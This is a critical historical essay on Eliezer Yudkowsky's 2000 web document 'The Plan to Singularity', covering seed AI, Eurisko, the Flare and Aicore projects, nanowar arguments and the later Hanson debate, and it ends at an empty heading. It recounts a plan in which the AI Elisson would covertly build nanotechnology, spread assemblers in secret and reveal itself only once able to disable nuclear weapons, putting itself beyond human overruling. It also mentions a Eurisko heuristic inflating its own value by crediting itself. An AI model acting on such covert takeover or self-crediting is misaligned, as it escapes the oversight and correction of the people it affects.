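# Yudkowsky's "The Plan to Singularity" (2000): an early strategy for building self-improving AI

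## Why Yudkowsky wanted AI before nanotechnology, 1996–1999

*The Plan to Singularity* is a book-length web document that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, published on 1 January 2000, at age 20. It describes how a small group of volunteers and donors might bring about an artificial intelligence that improves its own design until it surpasses human beings. Yudkowsky wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected that otherwise weapons built with molecular nanotechnology would destroy humanity. He proposed a new programming language, an open-source AI industry and a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute to achieve this.

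Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge observed that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such experiments even faster would create a world as foreign to us as ours is to the animals. He expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky used the word for the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that, as a goal, it meant the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe".

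In this literature, nanotechnology means the technology that the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s, in which molecular machines called assemblers would build objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Yudkowsky had known about the idea since he was eleven. By the late 1990s, a company called Zyvex was trying to build an assembler, and Drexler's Foresight Institute was studying how to keep the technology safe.

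Yudkowsky argued about these ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for libertarian-leaning transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Mindplex, in *An extropian festival* (2026), described the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate there. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion followed.

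### Seed AI and Eurisko

One of the commenters, the philosopher Max More, doubted that human-level AI would immediately lead to anything drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a self-improving AI that were relevant to the question, then realised that the list needed its own page, which became "Coding a Transhuman AI". He released it half finished, at 210 kilobytes, in the notice *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, dated 7 September 1998.

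A "seed AI" is a program that starts below human ability and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence gained each time to make the next redesign, until it passes the human level. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered Max More using three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware the AI can use, which is more or less fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent AI can better optimise its own code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again.

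Whether this loop keeps going depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next. As a simplification, suppose each gain produces another *r* times as large. With *r* = 0.5, the gains add up to twice the first one and the process stops, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. With *r* at 1 or above, the gains continue until something outside the loop limits them. He called this threshold the Transcend Point. He expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, because a program that does not understand its own overall design can speed up its existing parts but cannot write itself new abilities. He thought a program that got past this bottleneck would rise abruptly through the human range of intelligence.

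Yudkowsky himself raised a good argument for More's side. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, so there may be a universal barrier at that level. He replied that the human brain is wired by a process directed by the genes, which is much cruder than human intelligence, so the human case tells us little about a mind that edits its own code. That seems right, but it only removes a reason to expect *r* to fall below 1 and doesn't show that *r* would stay above 1. He called his claim that architecture was the last bottleneck "just a guess".

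The closest thing to a working example was Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, traced it to the failure of Lenat's earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. It reached arithmetic and the prime numbers but faltered after about 200 discoveries, and the share of its ideas that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He therefore had Eurisko store each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a set of labelled slots, so that the program could use its heuristics to examine and improve the heuristics themselves.

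Lenat tried Eurisko on Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. He coded 146 concepts from the game, and Eurisko ran about 10,000 simulated battles, adjusting a numerical "Worth" for each concept. The Worth of energy guns dropped from 500 to 100 because cheap armour stopped them. Most human players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small guns. It won the 1981 championship easily, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules at short notice.

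In the plan, Yudkowsky ranked Eurisko above every other AI program yet written and considered it the best example of a seed AI. He judged a program promising if it had done at least one thing that no human had, and he said Eurisko had done this in fields from game-playing to circuit design. Eurisko had also rewritten parts of itself to run more efficiently.

The evidence was thinner than the ranking suggests. In *EURISKO article obtained*, posted on 7 December 1999, Yudkowsky announced that he had just obtained Lenat's paper "The Nature of Heuristics", which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen. He had still not seen the source code. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko 40%, because he had weeded out errors each morning. One heuristic seemed to grow steadily more valuable only because it was entering its own name as the creator of other successful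 concepts. Eurisko was Yudkowsky's best example of self-improvement, but its self-improvement had stalled. It could not program new domains for itself, which Yudkowsky acknowledged and counted as an instance of his architectural bottleneck. Outsiders could not check much of this for decades, because the code was found in Stanford's archives only after Lenat died in 2023, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry on the program by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox.

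### Working backwards to a path

"Coding a Transhuman AI" described the last stage of a project whose earlier stages Yudkowsky had not yet worked out. He found them by working backwards, asking what each stage would require. A seed AI could develop from a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) able to optimise itself, and such a compiler could develop from Flare, a programming language he was then sketching. According to his private notes, he saw the connection in the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he wrote that he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". He then decided to write the plan, which presents the technologies in the reverse of the order he thought of them.

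Five weeks later a list member asked whether he had started building. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, on 2 June 1999, Yudkowsky replied that he first needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community that wanted the project done. His most concrete worry was hardware. Chipmakers would keep building faster machines only if ordinary software made use of them, and he thought Microsoft's software no longer did. He wanted word processors and accounting programs that became qualitatively better with more computing power, as Eurisko and the chess machine Deep Blue did, and this required a new programming language.

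### The argument for haste

Appendix A of the plan explains its urgency, starting from the premise that the future, left alone, ends in nanowar. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture in detail how this would happen, but he foresaw powerful organisations racing to develop military nanotechnology, denying it to everyone else, and using it for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. In a post to the list on 5 January 1999, *Re: Major Technologies*, he had written that nanotechnology is more destructive than nuclear weapons, gives less visible warning while under development, favours whoever strikes first, and brings larger rewards for use. In his view, deterrence would fail, and a threatened nuclear power might attack before its rival's nanotechnology programme was complete.

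His second premise was that civilisation "ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds", and that no other state lasts. The task was therefore to shift probability from the first outcome to the second, and he was not particular about which better minds. He thought trying to hold nanotechnology back would not help, because he could dissuade only the people he had influence with, and those were probably the least dangerous developers.

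To choose which better mind to build, Yudkowsky used "CRNS" (Current Rate No Singularity) dates, his estimates of when each technology would arrive if nobody sped it up and none of the others came first. In 1995, *Wired* had quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky turned this into a curve, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and new investment.

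| Technology | CRNS date | Years behind nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | – |
| First adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking a mind to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| Contributors with brains modified in childhood | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading (moving a human mind into a computer) | 2040 | 30 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 | 50 |

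Yudkowsky expected every technology that might save the world to arrive after nanotechnology, which might end it. He didn't expect AI to be the first of them, since his date for re-engineered adults was five years earlier and his date for the headbands was the same as AI's. He favored AI because he also assumed it was easy to invest in and comparatively easy to accelerate. Programmers anywhere could contribute code, while brain surgery needed a hospital and uploading needed a huge laboratory or nanotechnology itself. AI had to arrive at least ten years sooner than he expected, so the target was 2005 to 2010. If the tails of his first probability curve for nanotechnology are equal, the chance of nanotechnology before 2007 was 17.5%, so an AI finished in 2005 had a better than 80% chance of coming first. Using his revised midpoint, an AI finished in 2010 had about even odds.

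Before Yudkowsky published the plan, den Otter, a regular on the list, challenged its 2040 date for uploading. He pointed out that if assemblers arrived in 2015 and were as potent as Yudkowsky believed, uploading should follow by about 2020. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, on 5 August 1999, Yudkowsky answered that 2040 assumed no nanotechnology. Once nanotechnology existed, he expected military "goo" (self-replicating weapons) within three months, spaceships within six, a working lunar colony in two years and uploading in four. Uploading would therefore come too late either way, thirty years late without nanotechnology or nearly four years after the weapons with it. This is a good reply if those intervals are roughly right, but he did not explain how he derived them. den Otter also could not find the 2040 date in the Ralph Merkle paper that Yudkowsky cited for it. Yudkowsky conceded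 that he might have the wrong source, but the plan still gives 2040.

### The decision example

Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "navigation", the art of choosing between futures. In his simplified formalism, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability under a given action, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, action 1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for action 2 the chances are 20% and 45%.

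He assigned no values, so the example has no answer until someone supplies them. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar *v*, and every other outcome 0. Then:

- Action 1: 0.50 + 0.30*v*
- Action 2: 0.45 + 0.20*v*

The totals are equal when 0.05 = −0.10*v*, so *v* = −0.5. If nanowar is less than half as bad as the Singularity is good, action 1 has the higher total. At *v* = −1 the totals are 0.20 and 0.25, so action 2 is better despite its smaller chance of a Singularity. Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was "don't lose permanently", which suggests a *v* well below −0.5.

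Yudkowsky wrote that he never did this arithmetic himself. He used rules of thumb drawn from it, chiefly that an effort's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities and how much the futures differ in value. He thought estimates within an order of magnitude were good enough, and that navigation was the wrong tool if small changes in the model changed the advice. He applied this reasoning to people who wanted the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human rather than an AI. He argued that even if their preference was right, sabotaging AI research would invite retaliation, lower the odds of both kinds of Singularity, and so raise the odds of nanowar.

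### The list debate of 1999

The Extropians had already debated much of this in a March and April 1999 thread titled *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. His most realistic estimates were 2020 for a seed AI and some time before 2015 for nanowar, though his most optimistic date for the AI was 2006. On 25 March, den Otter replied that superintelligence was the greater danger. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a Power, the list's word for a superintelligence, would have everyone entirely at its mercy. Den Otter argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until able to become a Power personally. Failing that, den Otter proposed that a small group pool its money and brainpower and transcend together.

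Yudkowsky replied the same day that avoiding both dangers was impossible. He argued that a Power might be benevolent, while goo could not decide to spare anyone. If only the first human to transcend could survive, people would all sabotage one another, and no individual's chance of survival could exceed one in a hundred. He concluded that building an AI Power as fast as possible was best "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

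That conclusion depends almost entirely on nanowar being close to certain. Hours later, Yudkowsky called whether the Powers would treat humanity well a "fifty-fifty coinflip", though he thought this chance was still about ten times better than that of all other happy outcomes combined. He believed at the time that any sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same truth, whatever ideas it started with. If the decision example includes the coin flip and treats a bad Singularity as equal to nanowar, the switching point moves from −0.5 to −0.2. Caution is then the better choice over a wider range of values, which gives den Otter's complaint some force.

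Billy Brown, another member of the list, also wanted to move quickly, because people would die waiting for practical immortality. He rejected the premise of the nanowar argument, since he thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies without an early seed AI. He also saw little risk of a bad Singularity.

Lyle Burkhead rejected the assumptions that the participants shared. On 29 March he told them that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could deny a 1% chance of Earth's destruction, and asked why it shouldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. This answer is weak because it shows only that a high figure is possible, while the argument for haste depends on its being likely.

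Burkhead's second post, on 4 April, was more practical. It listed three ways to get people to fund the project: present it as research with military uses, as a business, or as a religion. Burkhead thought the business was wisest, provided that each step made a profit, as Stephen Wolfram had managed with the mathematics program Mathematica. But Burkhead would not contribute, arguing that doubling the number of transistors does not imply doubling intelligence. Yudkowsky feared the attention that military research would attract, and refused to found a cult. He also rejected the business, saying that a limited commercial AI would fail unless he gave up his design for a "crystal intelligence", and that he would spend the rest of his life supporting the product. He considered runaway self-improvement the only alternative to "eight centuries of programming". Yet the plan he published nine months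 later begins with something close to what Burkhead had advised: a deliberately "crystalline" AI that was meant to cover its own costs by making software cheaper to write.

den Otter did not give up. In July den Otter described the seed AI approach as "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky remarked that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop the Singularity. In the August exchange on uploading he gave more ground. He worried about people abusing AI, and wondered whether any technology capable of saving the world would be capable of blowing it up two years earlier. What he offered against this was the sharp snap from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck the early stages would be too weak to threaten anyone, the final ones too intelligent for anyone to control, and the stages in between too brief to matter. The snap was the same guess about returns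 to intelligence that he had put to More a year before.

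## The technical route set out in January 2000

"The Plan to Singularity", which Yudkowsky announced on 1 January 2000, divides the route to the Singularity into fourteen stages. Most of them involve developing Flare, a programming language, or Aicore, an AI architecture. The two projects would start separately, gradually merge, and end in a seed AI called Elisson. Yudkowsky had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning software that someone advertises before it exists. The first version of Aicore was "simply an idea" that needed at least a month's thought to become a design.

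### Why source code came first

Yudkowsky wanted Aicore's first subject to be computer programs. Earlier AI companies had attracted investors by promising to replace human experts, a promise he considered risky. He proposed a duller product, a tool to help programmers write, debug and maintain ordinary business software. He also thought an AI would have a natural advantage in programming, because it could have a "codic cortex" to process code at a low level, as the human visual cortex does for sight. Humans have no equivalent for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel.

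Yudkowsky estimated that information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States. A large cut in the cost of software would therefore give companies a strong reason to adopt the AI and pay for its improvement. It would also prevent trouble in the software industry, where big projects were stalling, and so protect the demand that paid for faster chips. Most importantly, an AI is itself a program, so one that understood programs would be partway to understanding itself. Companies could fund much of the work on self-improvement even if they didn't care about the Singularity.

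### Domdules

Aicore's knowledge would come in "domdules", or domain modules, each giving the AI the ability to represent, notice, understand and invent things in one subject. One of Yudkowsky's example subjects was cash-flow analysis, which can be illustrated with a company's accounts. To represent cash flow, the AI needs data structures for its elements, such as payments, dates and invoices. To notice things about it, the AI needs small functions called codelets that attach simple facts to those structures, such as that a customer paid later than last month or that the balance will fall below zero on Friday. To understand these facts, the AI connects them to causes and goals, recognizing that the late payment is causing the shortfall and that the shortfall matters because wages are due. To invent, it starts from a goal, such as never being overdrawn, and produces a new payment schedule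 that achieves it.

The developer would write only the cash-flow domdule. Aicore would supply general domdules for causes, goals and similarity, along with skills such as prediction and planning. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in cash flow. A language domdule might let a manager ask the AI questions in English.

Yudkowsky did not expect domdules to work together smoothly at first. The designer of an early domdule might have to know about each other domdule it had to work with. That could be a serious obstacle, because 100 domdules make 4,950 pairs. He hoped that two domdules could often work together simply because both were designed to work with the general domdule for causes, which would reduce the integration work to about one job per domdule. He rightly called the work of combining domdules a key parameter for the industry.

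### From Flare Zero to Aicore Two

Flare was to be an "annotative" language, with programs and data written in XML, a text format that encloses each piece of information in labelled tags and makes it easy to add more. Yudkowsky thought such a language would be closer to human thought, because people also reason by noting arbitrary facts about things. It suited Aicore, whose codelets work by attaching facts to things. The first version, Flare Zero, would have 50% to 80% of the functions he wanted. He expected Flare to help most with programs that apply rules written for people, such as regulations. Flare was conventional enough to hand to another programmer, and the AI work could begin without it, in Python.

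Aicore One, or Chrystalyn, would be "crystalline" in that programmers would write its codelets by hand and each codelet's meaning would be obvious to a human. It would be able to work on itself at least as well as Eurisko could, but it could not learn new domains independently or change its own architecture. Yudkowsky thought it might translate between data formats, move programs from one operating system to another, and spot bugs. He compared it to a flat picture of a mind, which later releases would turn into a sculpture and then into a mind.

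Flare One would be the complete language. It would express even a running program's changing state in XML and include features for code that examines itself. Chrystalyn would now help inside the programmer's editing tools. At least a year later, Flare Two would build the AI into the language. Programmers would turn each software library into a domdule by labeling its functions and teaching the AI what people use them for. A programmer could then state a goal and leave the AI to call the right functions.

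Aicore Two would be a new release written in Flare, with the most popular domdules built in. It would come with the Planetary AI Pool, a shared store of heuristics, concepts and domdules that AIs had developed. One word processor might learn to offer the date and time to a user making periodic entries in a document, and others could download what it had learned. Yudkowsky doubted that the Pool would amount to a global mind, because it would use enormous computing power to tweak bits of code but be no more intelligent than the best machine taking part. He also worried that all the interesting results would arrive in the first two days, a problem much like the one that Lenat's AM had run into.

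### The self-optimizing compiler

After a few years of this, Aicore would have domdules that could follow the logic of Flare programs, and others that could read different languages and translate them into Flare. It could treat a Flare program as a prototype and write a faster equivalent in C++ or machine code. It would also learn to recover readable, commented source code from machine code. No part of the AI's own program would then be opaque to it, and it could begin to optimise itself. Yudkowsky also expected that an AI written entirely in Flare would no longer run "like molasses" and would become easier to experiment on.

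Yudkowsky credited the self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another contributor to the Extropians list. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) had called better software development tools the most cost-effective investment for bringing the Singularity closer, because a system that writes better software can use it to increase its own abilities. In Clemmensen's system, people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, calculated and displayed, so no breakthrough in cognitive science was needed. Yudkowsky kept the loop of self-improvement through programming tools but eventually took the human out of it, which brought back the need for such a breakthrough.

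An AI that understood code could also spread existing programs across many processors. Yudkowsky thought chipmakers built ever larger single processors because programmers did not know how to use a thousand small ones. If AI removed this obstacle, supercomputers might have billions of processors. He did not rely on such machines, because new hardware takes too long to arrive.

### Aicore Three and Elisson

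Aicore Three would start removing the shortcuts. It would learn for itself how to connect domdules, and if this worked on the existing ones, Yudkowsky expected a huge leap in intelligence as years of separate work came together. The AI would also get explanations of its code that it could understand and use to improve that code. Even so, he thought this would probably produce a superbly optimised program that could not do scientific research or discuss philosophy. He considered self-modification "necessary, but not sufficient" for takeoff, which also required a spark of creativity.

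Yudkowsky described one further stage that he did not want to hurry. If Flare and Aicore merged completely, people might program computers just by saying what they wanted. He thought such ubiquitous AI could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, and that the Singularity did not depend on it.

Elisson was the AI meant to begin improving itself. Its programmers would explain every level of the design to it, from the code to the reasoning behind the architecture. They would define better thinking as representing, predicting and manipulating reality better, and give Elisson the means to judge mind designs by that standard. The project would probably start once Aicore Two had made AI mainstream, and would draw directly on Aicore Three and later versions. To meet the 2010 deadline, Yudkowsky allowed four years for Aicore to gain a substantial user base and six for everything else.

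The least developed part of the route is how the spark would arise. Yudkowsky argued that innovation is possible in theory by searching through all possible designs, so it should be possible in practice for a self-modifying mind that understands search. This doesn't follow, because a design with only 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> variants, and an AI could understand how searches work without knowing which variants to skip. The earlier stages would produce tools, money and experienced programmers, and Yudkowsky said these stages existed only to create "the largest possible support base". The people working on Elisson would still have to solve the hardest problem.

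### Transcendence

The final stage begins when Elisson makes a major rewrite of itself, shows flashes of real intelligence, and reaches the limits of its hardware. Yudkowsky considered three cases. The Singularity Institute might already own a powerful enough machine. It might be able to rent one for a few days, at a price of a couple of million dollars, and would do so quietly. Or no machine might be powerful enough, in which case the researchers would try the best one available, fail, and continue their work until a significantly better supercomputer appeared.

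Given adequate hardware, he expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, then take over the effort and develop nanotechnology. He guessed that it would need a couple of days for this, though it might take anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. He thought the Institute should already have a small laboratory in its basement, because an AI only somewhat above human level might have trouble renting one unnoticed. The laboratory would have a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. Elisson's assemblers would spread and reproduce in secret, and the AI would reveal itself only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, probably a few hours later.

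Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base". To prevent nanowar, he proposed that his own side get the technology first, in secret, and use it to disarm everyone else. A government that suspected this plan would have the same reason to attack early that he had given for expecting nanowar.

### The AI's goals

Since nobody could overrule Elisson after that, almost everything would depend on its goals. The plan includes safety provisions at two earlier stages. In the Planetary AI Pool, self-improving programs would interact around the world, so Yudkowsky required Aicore Two to include a simple interim goal system in case a Transcendence began early. He saw a real possibility of a Transcendence with Aicore Three, so it needed a "safe, decrystallized, and fairly complete goal system" with almost all the precautions appropriate to a real AI.

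Yudkowsky says very little in the main text about what these goals should be. Elisson's explicit aim is to think better, which would help it achieve almost any other aim, good or bad. In the introduction, the AI improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". Yudkowsky also wanted committed Singularitarians in the top jobs, partly so that the leaders would not get "cold feet" when it was time to run the final program.

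The goals were interim because Yudkowsky expected the AI to outgrow them. In 1998 he gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value, at which point its interim goal system would collapse and it would do nothing. This fits his belief at the time that any sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same truth. Clemmensen had drawn the practical conclusion in 1996 that trying to build a "good" superintelligence was futile, because it would turn out good or bad regardless. Specifying the goals carefully is wasted work if Clemmensen was right, but if he was wrong, the plan gives control of the world to a mind whose only clear instruction is to become more intelligent.

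### Does self-improvement level off?

Yudkowsky expected Elisson to jump past human level through the same loop of self-improvement as in the reply to Max More. He again contrasted this loop with evolution, and saw no reason for the two processes to level off at the same point. He also claimed that Cro-Magnons are better programmers than Neanderthals, and inferred that programming ability rises sharply around the human level. The comparison is hardly evidence, because Neanderthals had no computers. He thought it improbable that Elisson would stop at human level, but if it did, the project would have to go public and hope for the best.

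Yudkowsky had been less confident in 1998, when he wrote that the outcome might depend on hardware. If the first seed AI used a hundred times the computing power of a brain, it would have a vast amount of spare power to use once it became efficient, and would far surpass humans. If it had only a tenth of a brain's computing power and was no more efficient than its creators could make it, it might stay at human level for years, though he guessed ten at most.

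A toy model with invented values shows why the comparison with evolution is not conclusive. Suppose that human ability is 100 units above an AI's starting point, that the AI's first redesign adds 10 units, and that *r* is the ratio of each gain to the one before. If *r* = 0.5, the total gain approaches 20 units and the AI stalls far below us. If *r* = 1.1, the AI passes us in the eighth round, has gained about 159 units after ten, and its gains keep growing. The ratio could also change, and if it dropped from 1.1 to 0.5 after the tenth round, the total would level off at about 183. Yudkowsky was right that a halt at exactly human level would be a coincidence, but a halt far below it would not be, and his argument does not rule that out. The model also leaves out time, so ten rounds could take hours or decades.

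Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on self-improvement in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from that dispute. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

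Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should be different.

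This objection applies to the plan's last stage, where one project suddenly overtakes the industry that supported it. The earlier stages are largely unaffected because Yudkowsky wanted an open-source industry to do most of the work. He had written that no single project with realistic funding could develop a mind.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the process that produced them. If most of a writer's work is thinking of good sentences, cutting and pasting might raise productivity by only 2%, not the 20% it seems to. Engelbart also depended on the outside world for most of his progress. A team that creates only 1% of the progress it uses gets a 0.5% benefit from becoming 50% more productive. An AI able to do the creative work itself would avoid both limits. This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it assumes an AI that can already do creative work.

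Some of his other examples count against his own earlier route. He considered an optimising compiler that makes itself 20% faster, which lets it find more optimisations in the same time. Even on generous assumptions, its total improvement goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. Eurisko, he wrote, also "ran out of steam". The plan's compiler was supposed to understand programs much more deeply than the compiler in his example, though he had never expected it to take off alone. He also mentioned once setting out to design a programming language and giving up when he realised that AI "wasn't about programming languages".

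Yudkowsky's positive argument went further than the plan had. A bond that pays $10 a year yields steady growth if the owner spends the interest, and exponential growth if the owner buys more bonds with it. An AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with goes further than reinvesting, because it improves whatever is making the improvements. Yudkowsky thought such a process should either flatline or explode, since moderate growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He expected an explosion because evolution had shown no sign of diminishing returns on the way to the human brain, which is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. This is better evidence than the Neanderthals, but it comes from blind selection, and he admitted that intelligent redesign might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not. Hanson was unpersuaded because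 earlier innovations had also opened new channels for growth, and he wanted to know how different this one was.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the step from intelligence to nanotechnology. By 2008, Yudkowsky's scenario had the AI ordering custom proteins online, with a 72-hour turnaround, instead of using a basement laboratory. Hanson was struck by how much this assumed of a "week-old box", which would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, are already fairly general factories that can copy themselves. That helps show that the materials would be adequate, but Hanson was asking how the AI would get the knowledge to use them.

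In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute using *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. It plays the same role as the ratio in the toy model. A *k* below 1 means an "intelligence fizzle", which would happen if, for example, ability grew only as the logarithm of the work invested, because reinvesting the gains would then add less and less. A *k* slightly above 1 means "combustion", a gradual speeding up of the whole economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. A *k* far above 1 means an explosion.

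The comparison also applies to speed. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that could improve itself by rewriting software, without waiting for new chip factories, would be closer to the reaction without the delay. Yudkowsky still thought an explosion more likely, again citing human evolution. But he wrote that nobody knew well how hard it would be to improve a general AI's problem-solving ability, and he presented the returns on doing so as an open problem.

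## Money, organisation and first revisions, 2000–2001

Getting from Flare to Elisson required far more work than Yudkowsky could hope to hire a team to do. He therefore wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI, companies to build on it, and a small nonprofit to coordinate the effort. His model was the Web, where a few teams had developed the basic protocols and everyone else had supplied the pages.

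### Open source and an industry

Flare and Aicore would be open source, so anyone could use them, read their source code and submit changes, as with the Linux operating system. Yudkowsky argued that every brilliant idea in a closed project drains resources, because somebody on the payroll has to make it work, while a good enough idea in an open project attracts more programmers. He expected users to contribute better designs as well as labour.

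Yudkowsky thought many programmers would join for the chance to code an AI and save the world, but he didn't want to depend on that, so he also counted on cheaper software to attract companies. This division of labour relied on the AI's design, in which domdules sat on top of the Aicore infrastructure, so volunteers could share the infrastructure while companies sold domdules. An AI built around one simple algorithm could not be split up this way.

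Because the code would be open, anyone could copy it and take it in another direction, and companies that were happy with a debugging tool might see no reason to move on to Aicore Two and Three. Yudkowsky thought that using the licence to enforce a direction would only drive developers away. He planned instead to keep the project's software technically better than its rivals', and to make the architecture so modular that the project could absorb whatever a rival added.

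Patents were a more serious threat. A company might patent an algorithm that the AI needed, and because an American patent lasts twenty years, nanowar would arrive before it expired. Yudkowsky proposed a licence called "patentleft", under which anyone who developed a module that depended on Aicore would let open-source projects use any patent on that module. The licence could bind only people who used Aicore, so it offered no protection against other patent holders.

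### A nonprofit instead of a company

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for refusing venture capital. A startup takes years to build and usually fails, and he expected that by the time the company went public and could begin the real project, the planet would probably "have fried". An investor would insist on owning the architecture, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor would accept profit as a side effect of "the end of the human condition".

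Yudkowsky's comparison between ten paid developers and a thousand open-source volunteers is less convincing than it looks. He acknowledged elsewhere that volunteers need something they can run and see working, and his own schedule had Aicore reaching that point only after two or three years. Until then, a company with ten paid programmers would have been well ahead.

Yudkowsky did not object to other people getting rich. He imagined a firm that would sell technical support for Flare alongside the Institute, and called it "Crimson Headgear Inc." as a joke on the Linux company Red Hat.

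A nonprofit could take tax-deductible gifts and apply to private foundations. Foundations usually pay for a specific project, so Yudkowsky preferred individual donors, whose money he could spend where it would do the most good. He had read that even charities that solicit small gifts get about 80% of their money from a few large donors, and he hoped to make the Singularity the favourite cause of Silicon Valley's millionaires. If no foundation would pay for a general AI, he was willing as a last resort to build an AI that taught children mathematics.

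### Budgets and schedule

The plan ties the Institute's growth to its funding, and gives no dates for the stages.

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000–$12,000 | Legal work for a "skeleton" institute able to accept donations |
| $100,000–$1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist, offices and perhaps a minimal Elisson project |
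| $100 million–$1 billion or more | The whole path, including Elisson, research in cognitive science and a nanotechnology laboratory |

Yudkowsky warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude, because he could find very little information on what nonprofits cost to run. One of his few reference points was the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997. He was ready to skip stages if a rich donor turned up.

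Yudkowsky estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for three years. The budget of $100,000 a year would cover all expenses, including two full-time programmers, with one developer working on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore. Three part-time volunteers could start with no money, but progress would be slow. The lowest sum that he thought would definitely take the project to the Singularity was more than 300 times the full $300,000.

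The first money would go mainly to Flare, although the early AI work did not need Flare. Yudkowsky wanted an early success that would bring the Institute contacts and credibility, and Flare was easier to build than the AI and much easier to explain. He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year of handing it to another programmer, and to have a lasting community of users within three.

Meanwhile, he would spend six months to a year designing Aicore One. A version that "does something cool" would follow two to three years after the handover of Flare, and volunteers would need another year to prepare a release fit for business. That adds up to three or four years, and he thought four was the earliest he could realistically expect a substantial user base. He admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

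Yudkowsky arrived at the six years for the remaining work differently. He thought it pointless to schedule anything beyond Flare Zero and Aicore One, so he subtracted four years from the ten before the 2010 deadline, which was based on when he expected nanotechnology to arrive. The remaining work included Elisson and was the hardest part of the project.

### Who would choose the AI's goals

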